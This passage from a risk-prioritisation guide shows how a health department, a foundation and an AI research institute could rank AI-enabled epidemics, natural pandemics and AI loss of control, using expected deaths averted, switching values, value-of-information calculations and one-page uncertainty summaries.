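Biologists also need to know which new AI capabilities would change their priorities. The order in which to develop the possible safeguards that Dettman and colleagues sorted depends partly on what AI can do. The US National Academies' committee report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed AI tools built for biology, but not general chatbots.

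The committee found that these tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. The tools had limited ability to predict what would make an existing organism more dangerous, and none could design a new virus from scratch. The main obstacle was a lack of good data. Making and testing a design in a laboratory was another obstacle, and better AI did not necessarily remove it.

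These findings are now a historical baseline. Common Dreams reported that in August 2026 the journal *Science* published work in which scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to generate hundreds of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes the viruses as real and new to science. They are more than 90% similar to certain existing viruses and harm only one species of bacteria, and the scientists had not trained the model on viruses that infect plants or animals. The experiment does not show that AI can design a virus dangerous to people, but it does mean that the 2025 report can no longer support the claim that AI cannot design working viruses.

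The National Academies expected their findings to date, and recommended that the US government keep checking a series of "if-then" conditions. In general terms:

- If scientists collect good data on what makes viruses harmful or easy to spread, test whether AI models can learn to predict those traits.
- If models can predict them, watch for attempts to make existing organisms more dangerous.
- If models can reliably produce a working new virus, assess the risk of weapons.

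The committee started with data because a model can't learn without it, so a new dataset may give the earliest warning of a new capability. The last condition now looks nearly met for viruses that infect bacteria. A group that can test how far this ability extends, under proper oversight, would help establish how urgently others need to build safeguards.

The committee wants governments to pay for large, public biological datasets because these help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but some of the same data could help a model design something harmful. Restrictions can also delay useful research. The National Academies describe vaccine researchers who waited several weeks for permission to use an AI tool because its developers had blocked certain designs. A research group planning a new dataset should therefore decide which parts to make public before it starts collecting data.

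### When publishing would be dangerous

A finding that helps defenders can also help attackers. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* treats this danger as one of several factors in deciding whether to do or publish research, and recommends considering it early.

Waiting until the paper is written is risky because there may be no option left between publishing it in full and classifying it. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, American policy since 1985 has treated fundamental research as either open or classified. Classifying work that a laboratory has already done in the open is impractical, and journals given such papers have almost always published them in full.

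Suppose a biology project would prevent 100 deaths by improving vaccines, but publishing it has a 1% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 20,000 people. The expected harm is 200 deaths, so the project does more harm than good. If the laboratory shares the results only with vetted vaccine developers, the benefit might fall to 80 deaths prevented and the chance of misuse to 0.1%, which reduces the expected harm to 20 deaths. The project is then worth doing, but only if the funder, the laboratory and the staff agree to restricted sharing before they begin.

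Scientists sometimes reply that another laboratory will publish the same finding soon anyway. If so, holding back prevents only the harm that would occur before then. But the other laboratory's paper would also deliver the benefits, so the argument weakens the case for doing the project as well as the case against it.

One respondent to the 2025 survey worried that research on predicting new AI abilities, the top-ranked topic, would help developers build more powerful models and cancel out the gain in safety. An institute that shares this worry has another reason to prefer work on monitoring AI agents. But respondents noted that this work overlaps with surveillance, and they wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

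## One set of threats ranked for three institutions

The health department, the foundation and the AI research institute can use the same calculation to rank the same threats and get three different orders. In this example, each can spend a sum of money on one of three threats. The sums differ between institutions, so the results for the threats are comparable only within an institution.

Threat A is a human-caused epidemic, B is a natural pandemic, and C is loss of control of an AI system. The example omits AI-enabled cyberattacks to keep the tables short. All the inputs are illustrative except the two for threat A.

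| | A: human-caused epidemic | B: natural pandemic | C: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Deaths per event | 1.4 million | 5 million | 100 million |
| Expected deaths over five years | 21,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The 0.3% is the median expert's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The 1.4 million comes from Righetti's AI scenario and is probably too low for the epidemics in the survey, because Righetti also counted smaller ones. But even using Righetti's input of 2.5 million deaths per event would leave all three rankings unchanged.

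The next table multiplies each expected loss by the share of it that the institution's action would remove.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health department: share removed | 5% | 2% | 0.001% | |
| Health department: deaths averted | 1,050 | 10,000 | 5 | B, A, C |
| Foundation: share removed | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.05% | |
| Foundation: deaths averted | 105 | 50 | 250 | C, A, B |
| AI research institute: share removed | 0.2% | 0.001% | 0.005% | |
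| AI research institute: deaths averted | 42 | 5 | 25 | A, C, B |

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which British officials use to compare spending options, restricts summary figures like these to options with the same objective. All nine figures meet that condition because they measure deaths averted over five years. The Treasury also reduces the weight of later health benefits by 1.5% a year, which would lower every figure by 3 to 4% without changing any of the rankings.

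### Why the orders differ

B and C each have an expected loss about 24 times as large as A's. An institution should therefore put A ahead of either one only if the share of A's expected loss it can prevent is more than 24 times the share it can prevent of the other threat's.

The health department's vaccines, hospitals and disease surveillance work against both kinds of epidemic. The department can remove 2.5 times as large a share of A as of B, far less than the 24 times needed to rank A first, so B comes first. C comes last because the department has no authority over AI companies.

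The foundation can remove ten times as large a share of A as of C, but that isn't enough to move A ahead of C. A ranks second, even though B would kill far more people, because the foundation can remove 50 times as large a share of A as of B. This is partly because governments already pay for most work on natural pandemics.

The AI research institute ranks an epidemic (A) ahead of loss of control (C) because it can remove a larger share of A. Its tests of whether AI models help attackers can lead to safeguards within a few years, so it removes 0.2% of A. It removes only 0.005% of C, where the research is harder and developers may not adopt the results.

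None of the three institutions should divide its money in proportion to expected loss, although this is common advice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites an international standard, ISO 31000, as recommending it. Under this rule, the health department would put 49% of its money into B, 49% into C and 2% into A. If benefits are proportional to spending, it would prevent about 4,900 deaths, compared with 10,000 if it spent everything on B.

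### If loss of control is ten times more or less likely

C's probability is the weakest input. The Delphi panel's figure for AI systems pursuing their own goals comes to about 3.7% a year, but it includes catastrophes far smaller than C. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey implied 0.02 to 0.2% a year for all AI-related catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Because these estimates differ so much, testing a range from 0.01 to 1% a year is reasonable.

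| C's chance per year | Health department | Foundation | AI research institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.1% | B, A, C | C, A, B | A, C, B |
| 1% | B, A, C | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| First choice changes | Never | Below 0.042% | Above 0.168% |

The last row gives what the Treasury calls a switching value, the point at which one option ranks below another. The foundation's switching value is 0.042% because at that value C would avert 105 deaths, the same as A.

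The health department can ignore the dispute over C's probability when it ranks the threats. Even at the Delphi panel's estimate of 3.7% a year, the department's action against C would avert only 185 deaths. The dispute matters a great deal for the other two institutions. Both of their switching values lie within the 2026 survey's range of 0.02 to 0.2%, so that range is too wide to determine either institution's first choice.

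Because the calculation only multiplies, an error in C's death toll or in the share removed has the same effect as an equal percentage error in C's probability. Small errors can also combine to change the ranking. If C's probability were half as high and the foundation's grants removed a fifth less of the threat than expected, the grants would avert 100 deaths and C would rank below A.

### What a better estimate is worth

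A study is worth most when it could change a decision, so the three institutions should value the same study of loss of control very differently.

Suppose all three institutions think there is a 50% chance that C's true probability is 0.01% a year, a 45% chance that it is 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is 1%. The weighted average is 0.1%, the figure in the main calculation. The table compares choosing one threat now with choosing after a study that reveals C's true probability.

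| Average deaths averted | Choosing now | Choosing after the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Foundation | 250 | 290 | 40 |
| AI research institute | 42 | 52 | 10 |

Half the time, the foundation would learn that C's probability is only 0.01%. It would then switch to A and avert 105 deaths instead of 25, a gain of 80. Since this happens half the time, the expected gain is 40. The institute would switch only in the 5% of cases where C's probability is 1%, but it would then avert 250 deaths instead of 42.

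No real study would reveal the exact probability. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017), a paper on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what to spend. The foundation should therefore give up at most 40 averted deaths for a better estimate.

The health department would gain more from studying its own measures. For example, it could run an exercise to test whether hospitals can distribute a vaccine as fast as its plan assumes. If the department's measures removed only 0.2% of B instead of 2%, they would avert 1,000 deaths, and A would rank first.

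### The inputs for epidemics can change too

The experts' estimate for AI that matches top virologists on a test is 1.5% a year. At that rate, the foundation's work on A would avert 525 deaths, and A would rank above C. The later median from Parry and colleagues is 0.2%. At that rate, the foundation would still rank C first, and the institute's work on A would avert 28 deaths, only three more than its work on C.

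The institute's top options are therefore nearly tied. It could reasonably choose the project that best fits its scientists' skills, or the one it can finish sooner.

Righetti cites an estimate of about 20 million deaths per influenza pandemic, four times the figure the example uses for B. With that toll, the foundation's work on B would avert 200 deaths and move up to second place. The other two institutions' rankings would not change.

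Most of the estimates Righetti compared give an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When Righetti excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A planner who uses an average death toll from a published study should check whether it includes these extreme epidemics, and handle them the same way for A and B.

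### What the health department should start first

Suppose the health department will eventually act on both A and B, but its staff can start only one this year and the other two years later. Each measure protects people for five years from the day it starts. Delaying A by two years would halve its benefit, perhaps because laboratories will by then have bought new equipment without security checks. Delaying B would reduce its benefit by only 4%, because the suppliers of a pandemic stockpile will still be there.

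Delay would result in 525 additional deaths for A (half of 1,050) and 400 for B (4% of 10,000). The department should therefore start with A, although B is by far the larger threat and its measures avert almost ten times as many deaths.

| | Deaths averted by A | Deaths averted by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B two years later | 1,050 | 9,600 | 10,650 |
| B first, A two years later | 525 | 10,000 | 10,525 |

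The difference is 125 deaths, or about 1% of the total, so the department should not hold up both programmes while it debates which to start first. If there is a serious chance that a new minister will cancel whichever programme comes second, the department should start with B, because losing B would lead to far more deaths than delaying A.

The result also depends on A's probability. If it were 0.2% a year, acting on A would avert 700 deaths, and delaying it would lead to 350 more deaths. Delaying B would lead to 400, so B should start first. A new forecast of human-caused epidemics could change what the department does this year, but it can ignore new forecasts of loss of control.

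### Signs that a ranking has gone wrong

A ranking can contain no arithmetic mistakes and still be a poor guide. Four signs should make an institution look again.

The first is that a single guess decides the order. In Righetti's model, the wide range of results comes mainly from uncertainty about how deadly the largest epidemics would be and how many biologists with doctorates would attempt an attack. Righetti's range for the number of such biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million people a year, a factor of 100. An institution might rank A first simply because it chose the top of that range.

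The foundation's ranking has this weakness, because C comes first only if its probability is above 0.042% a year. The foundation can keep the ranking, ask several people to estimate the probability before they see one another's answers, and begin with grants it can stop if the estimate falls.

Another warning sign is that all three institutions get the same order. Three threats can be ranked in six orders, so if the institutions' orders were unrelated, all three would match only once in 36 times. Agreement is more likely than that because the institutions use the same expected losses, but their powers are very different. Identical orders most likely mean that someone ranked the threats by expected loss without estimating the shares removed, or copied one institution's shares for the others.

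An order that matches last year's budget also deserves suspicion, because people tend to find reasons to continue what they already do. The match can be justified, since existing staff and equipment let an institution remove more of the threats it already works on. This is partly why the health department chose B. The order is especially suspect if the estimates have changed a lot since last year but the order has stayed the same and only the reasons for it are new. One remedy is to ask someone who has not seen the budget to estimate the shares removed.

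Finally, a ranking is suspect if the people who made it cannot name any finding that would change the order. They probably chose the order first and calculated afterwards. In the health department's ranking, C could not reach first place even if loss of control were certain every year, but other findings could change the order, such as an exercise showing that the department's pandemic measures remove only a tenth of what it expected.

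### Presenting the result on one page

Ministers and trustees often see only a summary, so the summary has to include the uncertainty. *All analysis is uncertain*, part of a guide for British government analysts, gives an example from 1997, when the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River at Grand Forks would crest at 49 feet. The town's levees could handle 51 feet, but the water reached 54. The forecast had a margin of 9 feet either way, and according to the guide, communicating that margin could have avoided several billion dollars of damage.

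Places in a ranking need ranges as well. *csranks* (2024), a guide to software for measuring uncertainty in rankings, gives the example of a 2018 comparison of school mathematics scores, in which the United Kingdom's true place could have been from 7th to 23rd. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets for a Broad Class* (2025) similarly warns about sending resources to a hospital whose top rank is unstable.

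The option with the highest central estimate should not always rank first. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) compares two invented pollution measures. A new technology has a net benefit of £60 million, give or take £20 million, and a larger clean-up team has a net benefit of £55 million, give or take £5 million. The Treasury prefers the team because the technology is riskier. A minister who saw only the central estimates would not be able to tell why.

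The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on checking analysis, supplies several other useful entries. It asks analysts to record how much each assumption affects the result, how reliable it is, who made it and why. It also requires someone independent of the analyst to check the analysis and suggests a "sunset date" after which nobody should use it.

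This is how the foundation could fill in a one-page form.

| Entry | The foundation's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which threat should receive the next grant? |
| Recommended order | C (loss of control), A (human-caused epidemic), B (natural pandemic) |
| Deaths averted over five years | C: 250 (range 25–2,500); A: 105 (70–525); B: 50 (10–200) |
| Possible places | C: 1st to 3rd; A: 1st to 3rd; B: 2nd or 3rd |
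| Chance that the event happens within five years | C: 0.5%; A: 1.5%; B: 9.6% |
| Reason for the first choice | Grants remove a smaller share of C than of A, but C's expected loss is 24 times as large |
| Assumption that matters most | C has a 0.1% chance a year; below 0.042%, A comes first |
| Evidence for that assumption | Weak: an illustrative figure, with no past events to check it against |
| Cost of delay | Not yet estimated; the foundation needs it before setting start dates |
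| Left out | Injuries, economic losses, cyberattacks, and deaths after five years |
| Estimated by and checked by | Two names and dates; the checker made none of the estimates |
| Do not use after | 30 June 2027, or the next major forecast of loss of control if that comes sooner |

The range for C comes from multiplying and dividing its probability by ten. A's probability ranges from 0.2% to 1.5% a year, and B's death toll ranges from 1 million to 20 million per pandemic. The possible places in the ranking come from changing one of these inputs at a time, so changing several together could move the threats further.

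The trustees will not be able to check in 2031 whether the grant averted 250 deaths. As the row on the chance of an event shows, there is a 99.5% chance that no loss of control happens in those five years, in which case the grant averts no deaths from it. The trustees will need other ways to judge the work, such as whether AI developers adopt the methods the grant pays for.

To find the assumption that matters most, the foundation can calculate a switching value for each input and judge how plausible that value is. A's probability could also change the first choice if it rose to 0.71% a year. But the range for A's probability spans less than a factor of eight, while the range for C's spans a factor of 100, so C's probability is the better entry for that row.

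On the health department's form, that row should describe the choice of which work to start first. It could read: "A human-caused epidemic has a 0.3% chance of happening each year. If that chance were below 0.23%, work on natural pandemics should start first."
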